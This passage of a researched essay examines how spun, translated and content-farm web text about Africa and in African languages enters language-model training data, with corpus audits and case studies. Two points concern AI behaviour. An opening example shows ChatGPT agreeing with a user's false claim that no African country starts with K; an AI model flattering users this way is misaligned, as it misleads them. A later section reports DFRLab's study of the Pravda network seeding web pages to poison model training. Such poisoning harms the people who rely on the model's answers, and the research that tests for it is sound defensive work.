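# Spun and recycled web text as a record of Africa and other under-documented regions

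## What spun and recycled web text is, and how it reaches a language model

Spun text is existing text reworded to pass as new. Someone may reword it with software that swaps in synonyms, by translating it into another language and back, or with a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Recycled text includes spun text as well as copied wire stories, mass machine translations and template pages, all of which add pages to the web without adding information. Developers train language models largely on web text, so this material can end up in what a model learns. This is most concerning for under-documented regions, such as large parts of Africa, which have few independent first-hand texts about them online.

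In October 2023, people who searched Google for an African country starting with K could get a featured snippet denying that there was one. A featured snippet is a passage that Google's software copies from a web page and shows above the ordinary links. Boing Boing's *Google returning AI nonsense in search highlights* (2023) quotes the answer: of Africa's 54 recognized countries, "none of them begin with the letter 'K'", and Kenya merely "starts with a 'K' sound".

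The passage began as an exchange with ChatGPT in which a user claimed, falsely, that no African country starts with K, and the chatbot agreed. The website LearnGPT, which later became Emergent Mind, published the exchange in early 2023 as an example of a ChatGPT error. Its owner wanted to teach people not to trust ChatGPT blindly, as Mazur explained in *Emergent Mind finally went viral* (2023). Google then displayed the exchange as an answer in a search snippet, and screenshots of it spread widely in August and again in late October. By November the snippet was drawing on a different page, which The Atlantic's *AI Search Is Turning Into the Problem Everyone Worried About* (2023) traced to Hacker News, a technology message board where a user had quoted the Emergent Mind page verbatim. Meanwhile, Google's experimental generative search, which composes its own answers, had paraphrased the claim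 for reporters at Futurism, who published the result in *Google's Search AI Is Absolutely Horrible at Geography* (2023).

Nobody outside Google can say exactly why the passage rose to the top, but a likely reason is that the transcript repeats the searcher's phrase almost word for word, while a correct page is usually a plain list of countries. The reason it stayed there is clearer. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president for search, told The Atlantic that the company removes a snippet by hand only if it breaks a policy, and that it leaves untrue but harmless snippets in place and works on the algorithm.

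Boing Boing described the text as content written to rank in search, from an abandoned project. But Mazur, the site's owner, says the page was a warning, and wrote in *Emergent Mind in The Atlantic* that the site was on "a long pause". So Google's answer about Kenya copied text that did not come from a content farm. Google's error also did not depend on a shortage of good text, since many correct pages about Kenya are online.

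### How spinning works

Most spinning serves search engine optimisation (SEO), the business of writing or arranging pages so that search engines rank them highly. Much SEO is ordinary good housekeeping. Spinning belongs to the abusive end, and its oldest method uses a template:

{Accra|Ghana's capital} {is|remains} {a busy|a lively|a vibrant} {city|hub}

The program picks one option from each pair of braces. With two, two, three and two options to choose from, it can produce 24 sentences, from "Accra is a busy city" to "Ghana's capital remains a vibrant hub". All 24 give the same vague fact, and none states that Accra is the capital of Ghana. An article of ten such sentences has 24 to the tenth power, or about 63 trillion, possible versions.

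The variety is meant to get past software that detects copies. Such software usually cuts each page into short overlapping runs of words and checks how many runs two pages share. "Accra is a busy city" and "Accra remains a lively city" share three of their five words, but none of the three-word runs in the first ("Accra is a", "is a busy", "a busy city") appear in the second, so the software scores the two sentences as unrelated.

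In *DSpin*, Zhang, Wang and Voelker (2014) reverse-engineered The Best Spinner, a program that sold for $77 a year. Its dictionary held 750,114 synonyms in August 2013. Users could set how often the program replaced a word, and the manual advised changing at least one word in four, because popular duplicate checkers compared runs of four words or more. The researchers used the dictionary to detect spun pages. The program leaves words outside its dictionary unchanged, so two pages that share many such words probably come from one original. On wiki sites that spammers had heavily abused, this test marked 36% of valid pages as spun and a further 32% as exact duplicates. The researchers chose these sites for their heavy spam, so the figures do not represent the web as a whole.

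The spammers whom Zhang and colleagues studied cared little about readers. Their spun articles linked to other sites, because search engines treat incoming links as a sign of value. The spammers even posted English articles on German and Japanese wikis.

Round-trip translation rewords an article without a synonym dictionary. Someone uses a translation program to turn an English article into French and then back into English. "The market opens at dawn" might return as "The market opens at daybreak". Because the software rewrites whole sentences, the result tends to read better than a synonym swap, but each translation can introduce mistakes, and the second carries over those of the first.

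A publisher can also skip the translation back into the original language and post the translated text itself, in as many languages as the software covers. For African languages this matters more than round-trip translation, because it creates pages in Hausa or Yoruba that no speaker wrote. One sign of such pages is high multi-way parallelism, meaning that the same sentence appears on the web in many languages. Another is translationese, the traits that mark a text as translated rather than written natively. Google's spam policies list both "synonymizing" and "translating" as ways of disguising scraped content.

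Rewriting by language model is the newest method and the hardest to spot. The operator asks the model to reword a news story, and the model can change the order of the argument as well as the words. In June 2024, the technology news site 404 Media paid a freelancer $365.63 for a site that used ChatGPT to produce copycat news. The site published 53 articles in one day. The reporter found the English perfect and the content, as far as he could tell, accurate. A model can also write without a source, and then it has no original story to keep its facts accurate.

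Recycling text is not necessarily deceptive. Newspapers have long printed wire copy, and Google exempts wire services and syndicated news from its rule against sites that lend their reputation to outside content. But if thirty papers reprint one agency dispatch about a flood in Mozambique, a reader of all thirty still has only one account of the flood.

### Why cheap pages gather where first-hand text is scarce

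A content farm is a site or platform that publishes large volumes of cheap text, written to rank in search and earn advertising money. Content farms predate generative AI. Demand Media, the best-known farm of the late 2000s, chose its topics by algorithm and commissioned freelancers to write about them. MediaShift's *Your Guide to Next Generation Content Farms* (2010) quotes a Demand Media executive on the company's aim of predicting an article's audience, advertisers and traffic before anyone wrote it.

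That prediction depended on search demand, advertising revenue and competition. Reason's *Where Can I Donate A Car In Dallas?* quotes a magazine profile that names the question in that title as the company's most valuable topic. People searched for it steadily, advertisers paid $15 to $20 for each click, and about 17% of people clicked on an advert when they saw the word "car". If those figures are right, each reader brought in between $2.55 and $3.40 in advertising, before middlemen took their share. The question also had "very little competition" from other pages, so a thin article could rank well in search results.

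Pages about under-documented regions face little competition in search results. A new page on restaurants in Paris has to outrank guidebooks, newspapers and decades of reviews. A page on hotels in a district town in northern Ghana may have only a handful of rivals, perhaps none written by anyone who has stayed there, so it can reach the top of the results even if it is poor.

Fewer people search for obscure places, and advertisers generally pay less to reach readers in poorer countries, so a content farm that paid a writer for each article might well have skipped a Ghanaian town. Falling production costs make such pages easier to profit from. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reports that one network spent less than $2.25 to generate each article page and covered its sites in advertising banners. Assuming, for illustration, that a thousand views earn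 $5, a $2.25 page would pay for itself after 450 views and a ten-cent page after 20. Farms therefore have more incentive to publish cheap pages about obscure places now than they did in 2010, and the most likely targets are topics that draw foreign money, such as travel or visas. This is a prediction from prices, without a count of the pages.

Existing counts cover AI-made sites in general. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells data on them, had identified 3,006 AI content farms by March 2026, with 300 to 500 more appearing each month. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) gives a much larger figure, more than 15,000 for French-language sites alone. The gap probably reflects different definitions or methods. Neither count shows how many of the sites cover Africa, although French is a main language of the press in much of West and Central Africa.

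In *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), Google announced a rule against mass-producing unoriginal content to manipulate search rankings, "no matter how it's created". Google penalizes pages that break the rule by ranking them lower or removing them from its results, but they remain on the web, where other companies' crawlers can still collect them.

### From a web page to a model

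Most open collections of training text begin with Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Ilyankou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus*, put it at about 250 billion pages, with three to five billion added each month. They also repeat the warning, which users often forget, that the archive is not a representative sample of the web despite its size. A page passes through roughly six steps on its way into a model, though developers vary the order.

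1. A crawler, which is a program that follows links from page to page, downloads the page and stores a copy.
2. Extraction software strips out menus, adverts and code and keeps the running text.
3. Language identification software labels the language of the page and so decides which corpus the page enters. A wrong label puts the text in the wrong language's collection.
4. A quality filter discards pages that fail simple tests, such as a minimum length, or that score badly with a classifier trained on text its makers consider good.
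5. Near-duplicate removal deletes pages that share most of their word sequences with another page.
6. In training, the developer runs the surviving text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts each next piece of text a little better. A claim that survives in twenty wordings drives that adjustment twenty times.

Each method of recycling text can get past a particular check in this pipeline. Template spinning breaks up the word sequences that near-duplicate removal depends on. Translation puts a page into another language's corpus, where the original is absent and would not match it anyway. Text written by a language model is fluent, so it tends to pass quality filters. Repetition may also disturb a model's calibration, the match between how confident it is and how often it is right, because twenty versions of one report can look like twenty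 independent sources.

Google's search software quoted the Kenya snippet directly from a page in its index, with no training involved. When the British fact-checkers Full Fact told Mazur that Google was also presenting as fact a creative-writing sample from the site about the health benefits of eating glass, Mazur quickly took the page down. Deleting a page can correct a search result once the search engine has rechecked the page, but it does not alter a copy already in a crawl archive, and a model trained on that copy keeps whatever it learned.

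### Text in a region's languages, and text about a region

Text in a region's languages is easily confused with text about the region. For Africa, the first kind is pages in Hausa, Amharic, Yoruba, Swahili and many other languages, on any subject, and the second is pages about African places, people and events, in any language. A Hausa report on English football is only the first kind, and an English travel page on Kano, the largest city in northern Nigeria, is only the second. A Kano newspaper's Hausa report on the city's market is both.

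Findings about web text in African languages do not carry over to English web text about Africa, or the reverse, because different people make the two kinds of text for different reasons and the pipeline treats them differently. Many African languages are low-resource languages, with little usable digital text however many people speak them, so a single operator with a translation program can flood their small corpora. The English corpus is enormous, but the few sentences in it about a given Nigerian district might be excellent or might all descend from one encyclopedia entry. Counting machine-translated pages in Hausa does not show which, and even a thorough audit of English pages about Nigeria would not show whether a model's Hausa comes from real Hausa. Nigeria's national newspapers publish mostly in English, so even first-hand local reporting is often missing from the African-language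 corpora.

A model's mistakes can be separated the same way. A model may fail on a question about Kano because it never learned the fact (a knowledge effect), or because the question was in Hausa, even though it had learned the fact (a language effect). Poor text about Kano would tend to cause knowledge effects, and poor text in Hausa would tend to cause language effects.

Language labels are a weak guide to place. Ilyankou and colleagues drew 119,700 documents from three Common Crawl releases, had a language model look for coordinates or street addresses, and checked its responses by hand. They estimate that 18.7% of web documents contain one or the other, with little difference between English and other languages. This figure doesn't indicate which countries the locations are in. The researchers also excluded descriptions that rely on landmarks, including those used to navigate informal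 settlements, so a page full of directions for a district where nobody uses street numbers may not be counted.

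## Who produces web text about African places

No study appears to have measured what share of the English or French web pages about African places is spun. No one seems to have counted the pages about African places in Common Crawl either. Researchers and journalists have studied particular producers, such as Wikipedia's editors, African newsrooms and platforms that pay writers by the click.

### Why the location study cannot fill the gap

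The nearest thing to a count is the estimate by Ilyankou and colleagues that 18.7% of Common Crawl documents hold coordinates or a street address. They designed their sample to estimate that one share for the archive as a whole. The usual formula for the sample size is

n = Z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

where p is the unknown share, e is the acceptable error and Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. They set p at 0.5, the value that demands the largest sample, and e at half a percentage point, which gives 38,416 documents. To allow for failed queries, they drew 39,900 from each of three releases, dating from 2019, 2021 and 2024.

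The figure is not broken down by country, and an address counts even if it is a placeholder such as "123 Main Street" in New York. One of the sample results is a job listing whose coordinates fall in Tanzania, which counts as much as a history of the nearest town would.

Splitting the same sample by country would not help much. About 22,400 of the 119,700 documents should contain a location. If Africa's share of these were 2.6%, its share of Wikipedia's place articles in 2013, the sample would include about 580 African documents, or roughly eleven per country. Eleven pages are too few to estimate the spun share for a country such as Malawi. A researcher would have to collect pages about Malawi first, probably by searching for place names, and then look for the original behind each one.

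### What Wikipedia covers, and who edits it

Wikipedia's coverage of a region is easier to measure than the web's because its editors attach coordinates to articles about places. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Information Imbalance*, which uses data from February 2013, Africa had 2.6% of these articles, but 14% of the world's people and 20% of its land. South Africa had about 8,500 articles and Egypt 6,500, while Rwanda, Lesotho and Sierra Leone each had fewer than 600.

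More recent figures conflict. A Wikimedia Foundation staff request from 2021 repeats an earlier estimate that 2.5% of English Wikipedia's content concerns Africa, including its people and history as well as its geography. But in *African science and tech 'missing' from Wikipedia* (2025), the foundation's communications chief, Anusha Alikhan, puts Africa at around 10% of Wikipedia articles. Her figure may cover all languages, including editions where bots wrote articles in bulk, but the article doesn't explain how the foundation counted.

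A popular comparison of Wikipedia's coverage of Africa and Antarctica has become less accurate with repetition. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Map Reveals Which Countries Wikipedia Discusses Most — And Least* (2009) reported that the Oxford geographer Mark Graham had found more articles about Antarctica than about any African country but one. *The Distribution of all Wikipedia Articles* (Graham, Hale and Stephens, 2013) counted 7,800 articles about Antarctica in a 2010 database, more than for any single country in Africa or South America. The New Statesman (2014) gave a later count of 14,959, also compared with single countries. Makura (2025), in *What AI chatbots really think about Africa*, wrote that Wikipedia has more content about Antarctica than about all of Africa.

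Makura's version is wrong, at least for the number of articles. In 2013, the seven best-covered African countries together had about 38,300 articles, more than twice the New Statesman's figure for Antarctica. Africa's 2.6% share of the 3,336,473 articles in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Geographically Uneven Coverage of Wikipedia* is roughly 87,000, nearly six times as many as Antarctica had. In a 2018 update, the Institute claimed only that Antarctica had more articles than most African countries, and put Africa's article count at 15% of Europe's.

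Most of the people who write about Africa on Wikipedia live elsewhere. Graham, Straumann and Hogan found that people in Britain, the United States, France, Germany and Italy made nearly half of the edits to 708,000 place articles in 44 languages from 2001 to early 2013 (Oxford University release, *Wikipedia world view 'shaped by editors in the West'*, 2015). Editors in low-income countries tended to write about richer, better-connected places rather than their own. In the last quarter of 2014, Africans made 1.3% of all Wikipedia edits, fewer than people in the Netherlands (Graham, *The geography of Wikipedia edits*, 2016).

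Only 16% of Wikipedia content about Sub-Saharan Africa came from inside the region, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Digging deeper into the localness of participation in Sub-Saharan African Wikipedia content* (2014). South Africa, Uganda, Mauritius, Rwanda and Zimbabwe raised that average.

Graham's team built a model that predicted a country's article count from its population, broadband connections and editing activity. Mali, Chad and Niger had more articles than predicted, and the team suspected that outsiders had written some of them for the sake of completeness. Such articles are not spun text, and an editor in Paris with a good library may write a better history of Bamako than a resident without one. Outsiders depend on what others have already published, though, so their articles are useful as summaries but add no first-hand account of the place.

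### Where African newsrooms get their stories

A newspaper in the region is a more likely source of first-hand text. Africa No Filter, the advocacy group that Makura runs, studied how African outlets report on other African countries. In September and October 2020 it analysed content from 60 outlets in 15 countries, surveyed 38 editors and held focus groups with 25 editors and correspondents. According to its report, *How African media covers Africa*, about a third of the stories came from non-African sources. DW's *How Africa reports on Africa* (2021) gives the share as 35%.

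According to Global Voices' *African media perpetuating harmful stereotypes about the continent, report finds* (2021), the French agency AFP supplied 14% of the stories, the BBC 9%, Reuters 4% and Al Jazeera 2%. Global Voices also wrote that outlets without correspondents take their stories "almost exclusively" from international wire agencies, but these figures do not show that, since AFP and Reuters, the only wire agencies among the four, together supplied 18%. The study also left out domestic news, so it does not measure how much of a Kenyan paper's reporting on Kenya is copied.

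The other two-thirds of the stories may not have been first-hand either. A Ghanaian site can copy from a Kenyan newspaper as easily as from a French agency, and 63% of the outlets had no correspondent in another African country.

Editors told Africa No Filter that agency copy is cheaper than keeping correspondents abroad. Ufuoma Akpojivi, a media scholar at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, gave DW another reason. He said many African countries lack a strong tradition of press freedom, and Nigerians tend to trust Western outlets more because they see them as free from political interference. African alternatives have struggled to sell their work. The African News Agency, based in South Africa, told DW that its direct publishing partners picked up about 50 of its stories a day.

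Newsrooms outside Africa also depend on the agencies. According to *Africa's Media Image in the 21st Century*, AFP, AP and Reuters employ most of the world's foreign correspondents, and the vast majority of news outlets have none in Africa. One dispatch may therefore appear on sites in Lagos, Nairobi and London. If those sites publish it unchanged, near-duplicate removal should catch most of the copies, so unedited wire copy is the easiest recycled text to clean up.

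Some local reporting probably never becomes web text, because a crawler that collects text cannot use a radio broadcast unless someone transcribes it. Radio is still the most common news source across the 38 African countries that the pollster Afrobarometer surveyed in 2024 and 2025, as Ohamadike (2026) notes in *Africa's dominant news source is underprepared for AI disinformation*. In those countries, 59% of people got news by radio at least a few times a week, compared with 38% for the internet.

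### Writers paid by the click

Opera News, a news app that came preinstalled on some Android phones, began in Nigeria and Kenya in 2018. A year later the company opened Opera News Hub, where members of the public could publish stories. By January 2021 the Hub had more than 100,000 registered writers and received roughly 10,000 stories a day, according to TechCabal's *Opera News is growing fast in Africa but has a quality problem* (2021). At that rate it received as many stories in nine days as Wikipedia had articles about African places in 2013, although many Hub stories were gossip or opinion and weren't about a particular place.

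Opera paid writers partly by results. One contract that Techpoint Africa saw offered a fixed fee per story, plus ₦360 ($0.99) for every 10,000 clicks and ₦1,800 ($4.97) for every 100 engagements, such as likes and shares. One like earned a writer as much as 500 clicks did. Neither bonus would cover the cost of travelling to a place to interview people, so copying a story and giving it a stronger headline made more financial sense.

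In *Chinese Digital Platform*, Emeka Umejei, a media scholar at the University of Ghana, studied what writers did under these terms. He analysed stories and interviewed writers in Lagos who had trained as traditional journalists. He found that stories on the Hub broke the platform's publishing rules, and that its recommendation software favoured soft news over hard news. Semafor's *The popular Chinese-owned app driving Nigerian clickbait* lists "Male Organ Padlock Invented" among popular headlines, and reports that Umejei judged some stories under such headlines to be "crude plagiarism".

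Collins Udeme, Opera's editorial manager for Nigeria, told TechCabal that the app had a quality problem, which he believed did not exist before the Hub. Opera warned, suspended or removed writers, and took down a disputed article if its writer could not explain where the information came from, but that check depended on someone complaining. A teacher told the same reporter that the app had carried a story that schools would not reopen, but they did reopen.

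This is good evidence that paying by the click encouraged poor text, some of it copied. It does not give a plagiarism rate or show how much of the Hub's output reached model developers. Readers saw the stories in an app, so a web crawler may have missed many of them.

### AI-written sites and invented experts

A content farm with a language model no longer needs freelancers. The French investigative journalist Jean-Marc Manach has a list of more than 15,000 French-language sites, according to Jordaan. Manach found that some of them translated stories from outlets such as Politico and Euronews, while others used a model to paraphrase French reporters to avoid accusations of duplicate content. Fewer than 300 operators had launched over three-quarters of the sites. More than 40 French media companies took legal action against one site that was plagiarising about 6,000 articles a day.

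Readers in Dakar or Abidjan can open those sites as easily as readers in Paris. By July 2026 NewsGuard had counted 3,749 AI content farms in 16 languages, including English, French, Arabic and Portuguese but not Swahili, Hausa or Amharic. There may be few such farms in the last three languages, or NewsGuard may not have looked for them.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that detection software labelled 9.1% of recent US newspaper articles as wholly or partly AI-generated. There seems to be no equivalent figure for African newspapers. Such a figure would not give the share of spun text anyway, because a reporter can use a model to write up original notes and a human can copy a story by hand.

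In February 2026 OpenAI reported that someone had used a ChatGPT account to write commentary under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, an academic who does not exist. The user prompted mostly in English, sometimes passed on instructions in Russian, and told the model to avoid long dashes so that the text would look human. Code for Africa, a network of data journalists and investigators, then traced the articles. It confirmed 42, which had appeared 77 times on at least 27 websites in eight African countries, according to Vanguard's *AI 'expert' exposed* (2026). Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper, had published articles under Godsin's name and removed them after the investigators contacted it.

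South Africa's Independent Media accounted for 45 of the 77 appearances. In September 2025 two of its newspapers and its website ran a Godsin article about secret American aid to Orania, an Afrikaner-only town. The company had to retract the article eight days later. By then the story was spreading, and a YouTube channel with nearly two million subscribers and a large Nigerian web forum passed it on. In a separate case, CJID's *Beyond Bots* describes Grégoire Cyrille Dongobada, a supposed expert in Paris who was invented using a dead man's stolen identity and whose byline appeared on more than 75 articles across more than a dozen West African countries.

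Seventy-seven pages are a tiny share of the web, but they may be a large share of the pages about American aid to Orania. They are also hard to filter out because they appear in established newspapers.

### From a republishing network to a language model

No one appears to have traced spun text about an African place from a website into a language model. The closest case concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin propaganda websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of items. Researchers at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) think the network almost certainly exists to influence what language models write. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, looked for the network's pages in Common Crawl.

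Researchers took the addresses of English-language Pravda pages from the site's sitemap, a directory that helps crawlers find every page, and checked them against Common Crawl's archive. The archive held 37 Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 in English a year later. The sitemap grew much faster than the archived total, so the crawler was collecting only part of what the network published.

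The researchers then tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, had learned such material. They gave it the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest. A base model has been trained only to continue text, not to act as an assistant, so it may recite passages that a chatbot would not.

They could not run this test properly on Pravda. The model's training data ended in December 2023, and the network published most of its material later. So they tried older texts from other sources:

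| Material | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 405B Base |
|---|---|---|
| Article by the Russian state outlet RT on US-Ukrainian "biolabs", January 2023 | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Recited almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No article recited |
| News pages of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Pages present, but the ones checked held no article text | No article recited |
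| Press release from Chinese state television, on a Glassbridge-linked site | Full text present | Recited almost word for word |

The Glassbridge news pages were empty because a script loads their articles, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts. The network's press releases were ordinary web pages, so the crawler captured them in full.

DFRLab concluded from the Doppelgänger result that a model does not necessarily train on a page just because it is in Common Crawl. That is true, since Meta filters and deduplicates its data first, but the test does not prove that Meta excluded these pages. The model's failure to recite them might mean that Meta removed them, or that they appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to memorise them.

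The successful recitations are also ambiguous, because they show that the text was in the training data but not which page it came from. DFRLab thinks the 17 captures probably explain why the model could recite the RT article. But Meta's deduplication may have reduced those captures to one, in which case copies on other websites would be a better explanation.

The evidence on Pravda shows only that its pages are in the Common Crawl archive. DFRLab predicts that these 40,000 pages will skew future models on matters of interest to Russian foreign policy, and thinks the effect will be stronger in languages with less training data. The pages make up about one in 50,000 of the roughly two billion items in a single Common Crawl release, so any effect would have to come from narrow subjects on which few other people write. DFRLab says the biolabs story could have an outsized influence partly because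 there is little non-Russian reporting on it. Many African districts have even less independent coverage, but none of the passages that DFRLab describes testing was about Africa.

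## What native speakers found when they read crawled corpora

Text in African languages is easier to check than text about African places, because anyone who reads Wolof can see whether a corpus labelled Wolof contains any. Since 2021, researchers have read samples from hundreds of such corpora in manual audits.

### How an audit works

An auditor takes a random sample of sentences or pages from one language's part of a corpus and asks someone who reads the language to label each item. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, set out the labels that later auditors borrowed:

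- Correct: the item is in the right language. It can be a natural sentence, a short phrase or boilerplate, meaning formulaic text such as "Reference number: 13634".
- Wrong language: the item is real text in some other language.
- Not language: the item is a string of symbols, a product code or a lone name.
- Incorrect translation: both sentences of a pair are in the right languages but mean different things. This label applies only to parallel corpora, which match each sentence with a translation.

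The formula that Ilyankou and colleagues used to size their Common Crawl sample also gives the margin of error here. Again at 95% confidence, and assuming that half the items are good, the margins are:

| Items read | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 percentage points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 385 | ±5 points |
| 9,604 | ±1 point |

The size of the corpus hardly affects the margin of error, so a hundred sentences from a corpus of 88,000 give about the same margin as a hundred from three billion. The formula works badly near 0% and 100%, where a different rule helps. If a reader finds nothing usable in 100 items, the true share of usable items is probably below 3%, and if the reader finds nothing usable in 20, it is probably below 14%. These margins account only for chance in sampling, not for a reader's labeling mistakes.

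### *Quality at a Glance*

Kreutzer's team recruited 51 volunteers who between them knew roughly 70 languages. They audited 205 language-specific corpora from five public datasets, usually reading 100 lines from each corpus. CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix are parallel datasets, while OSCAR and mC4 hold text in one language at a time. WikiMatrix comes from Wikipedia, ParaCrawl from selected websites, and the other three from Common Crawl. Google had already trained its mT5 model on mC4.

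Readers found no correct sentences in 15 of the 205 corpora, and in 87, fewer than half the sentences they read were correct. Four of the 15 were labelled as African languages: Wolof, Fula and Tswana in CCAligned, and Somali in OSCAR. The ratings were generous, because the team wanted an upper bound on quality and told readers to forgive translation mistakes that preserved the overall meaning. But the team also concentrated on the smallest corpora in each dataset, so 87 out of 205 is not an estimate for all the languages the datasets cover.

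The dataset builders missed these problems partly because of how they averaged. In mC4, 72% of sentences were correct if every language counts equally, but 93% if every sentence does, because English supplies 36% of the sentences and about 94% of the English sample was correct. A developer who checks the dataset as a whole mostly sees English and a few other large languages.

The table gives results for many of the African languages, as percentages of the sampled sentences. The second column of figures also counts incorrect translations, since a Hausa sentence paired with the wrong English sentence is still Hausa.

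| Language | CCAligned, correct pairs | CCAligned, right language | mC4, correct | OSCAR, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolof | 0 | 2 | – | – |
| Fula | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Tswana | 0 | 7 | – | – |
| Kikongo | 1 | 16 | – | – |
| Oromo | 2 | 33 | – | – |
| Northern Sotho | 4 | 27 | – | – |
| Shona | 5 | 86 | 37 | – |
| Bambara | 6 | 33 | – | – |
| Luganda | 6 | 74 | – | – |
| Lingala | 8 | 22 | – | – |
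| Hausa | 30 | 79 | 81 | – |
| Yoruba | 35 | 70 | 85 | 98 (of 64 sentences) |
| Sesotho | 49 | 89 | 57 | – |
| Zulu | 55 | 85 | 51 | – |
| Igbo | 58 | 87 | 56 | – |
| Amharic | 59 | 97 | – | 81 |
| Somali | – | – | – | 0 (of 42 sentences) |
| Swahili | – | – | – | 98 |

The Wolof, Fula and Tswana corpora were nearly worthless for any purpose, although CCAligned contained more than 230,000 sentence pairs in the three languages. Most of the Shona and Luganda text was in the right language, so it might still have been useful for training a language model, though it was useless for training a translation program. For Hausa, the share of CCAligned text in the right language was close to the share of correct sentences in mC4.

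The same language could also score well in one dataset and badly in another. Swahili scored 98% in OSCAR, 85% in ParaCrawl and 33% in WikiMatrix, where two-thirds of all the sampled pairs were incorrect translations. Many of the incorrect pairs had the same form but stated different facts. One matched an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as Britain's prime minister with a Dutch sentence naming Mark Rutte as the Netherlands'. Kreutzer and colleagues worried that a system trained on such pairs would produce fluent translations with false facts.

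Language identification caused many of the errors. Much of mC4's Shona was Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, and much of its Hawaiian was Twi, from Ghana. The software tends to label a language missing from its training data as the most similar one it was trained on. Filtering again with a better identifier raised the share of Lingala pairs that were correct from 8% to 80%, but discarded half of the correct ones and shrank the corpus from about 22,000 pairs to 3,000.

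Spam was another cause. Readers flagged 24% of the Oromo sample in CCAligned as pornographic, along with 18% of the Wolof, 14% of the Swati and 10% of the Tswana.

Some readers didn't know the language they were judging and used dictionaries and web searches. To test how well this worked, the team had non-speakers relabel samples that speakers had already labeled. When judging only whether a CCAligned pair was correct, the non-speakers agreed with the speakers 79% of the time on average. Agreement was much higher for Bambara (96%) than for Yoruba (72%), probably because most of the Bambara sample wasn't language, which non-speakers can easily recognize.

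The team also compared its scores with the performance of a translation model that Meta had trained on these and similar datasets. Across 21 languages, translation quality had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct sentences and 0.66 with the amount of data. Its correlation with the product of the two, which estimates the number of good sentences, was 0.73. These are correlations over a small set of languages, so they don't show how much a model would gain from cleaner text.

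### Audits of larger collections

After 2021, some corpus builders read samples before releasing their corpora. Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) audited 498 languages for MADLAD-400, a corpus made from Common Crawl, and dropped 79 of them.

*GlotCC* (Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze, 2024) is a corpus built from Common Crawl with 1,275 language labels, 252 of them for African languages. Kargaran and colleagues picked 653 of the languages at random and read 20 pages from each, or every page if there were fewer. On average, 93% of the text was in the right language, and in at least half of the languages all of it was.

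That is far better than mC4's 72%, but the two figures measure different things. Most of the GlotCC readers did not speak the languages they checked. They looked for clues such as a language code in the web address, a country flag or a contact address, and left out any language they couldn't identify, which may have raised the average. They also judged only which language a page was in. The samples were small, but the median GlotCC language has only 14 documents, so for many languages the auditors read every document. They found ten languages that their software did not know and had labeled as other languages, including the African languages Ikposo, Saxwe Gbe and Mango.

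*Better Quality Pre-training Data and T5 Models for African Languages* (Oladipo, Adeyemi and colleagues, 2023) introduced WURA, a corpus of 16 African languages along with Arabic, English, French and Portuguese. According to *Lugha-Llama* (2025), which describes a model trained on WURA, Oladipo's team inspected and cleaned the African text in mC4 and added more by crawling African websites. The crawling matters because cleaning can only remove text, and crawling an African newspaper adds some that local people probably wrote. Oladipo and colleagues report that their model was more than twice as effective as Google's multilingual T5 at answering questions across languages. Their model covers far fewer languages, so better data may explain only part of the gain.

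Developers still rely on these corpora. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) trained on WURA, MADLAD-400 and FineWeb2, a newer corpus from Common Crawl that covers more than a thousand languages. It reports 2.9 billion tokens (the word pieces that a model reads) of Swahili, with 1.05 billion from FineWeb2, 1.09 billion from WURA and 0.78 billion from MADLAD-400. This is a plain sum, and all three corpora draw on Common Crawl (WURA through mC4), so it may count some pages two or three times. The Amharic text, at just under a billion tokens, fell short of the training quota, so the model was trained on it twice.

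Few people have read FineWeb2's African text. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) calculated in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* that African languages make up less than 0.5% of FineWeb2's non-English documents. The acknowledgements of *FineWeb2* (2025) list nine people who inspected the parts in their native languages, and the volunteers of a community labelling project.

### How much of the text is religious

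In the smallest languages, much of the web text that is in the right language comes from churches. Kargaran and colleagues marked pages from popular religious sites such as jw.org, the Jehovah's Witnesses site. These sites supplied about 44% of the pages in languages with fewer than 100 documents, 6% in languages with 100 to 1,000, and 0.01% in languages with more than 100,000. The list covers Christian sites better than others, so the true shares may be higher.

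*A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues, 2026) compared two West African languages. Hausa has 80 to 100 million speakers, and Fongbe has about two million, mostly in Benin. The survey found about 170,000 words of Fongbe text, of which 134,000 (79%) were religious. The main source was jw.org, whose terms forbid using its text to train models. A developer who obeys those terms has about 36,000 words left, less than half the length of a typical novel.

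Religious text made up 105,000 of the roughly 7 million words in the Hausa total. The survey's categories for Hausa add up to only about 4 million words, but the religious share is below 3% of either total. Newspapers and national and international broadcasters publish in Hausa. The count included no news text in Fongbe.

Adjovi's team catalogued resources using each one's documentation and did not check what language the text was in or whether it was machine-translated. The Hausa list includes 230 million tokens from the Nigerian forum Nairaland, where people write mainly in English. A catalogue can therefore make a language appear to have much more text than a reader would find.

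Religious text differs from spun text because people generally translate it with care, but it is still recycled in one sense. Jehovah's Witnesses publish the same material in hundreds of languages, so a Fongbe page from their site has high multi-way parallelism, like a machine translation, and usually contains no information about Benin. A model trained mainly on such pages would learn Fongbe vocabulary for scripture but little of the vocabulary for markets, football or local government.

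### Correct text that adds nothing

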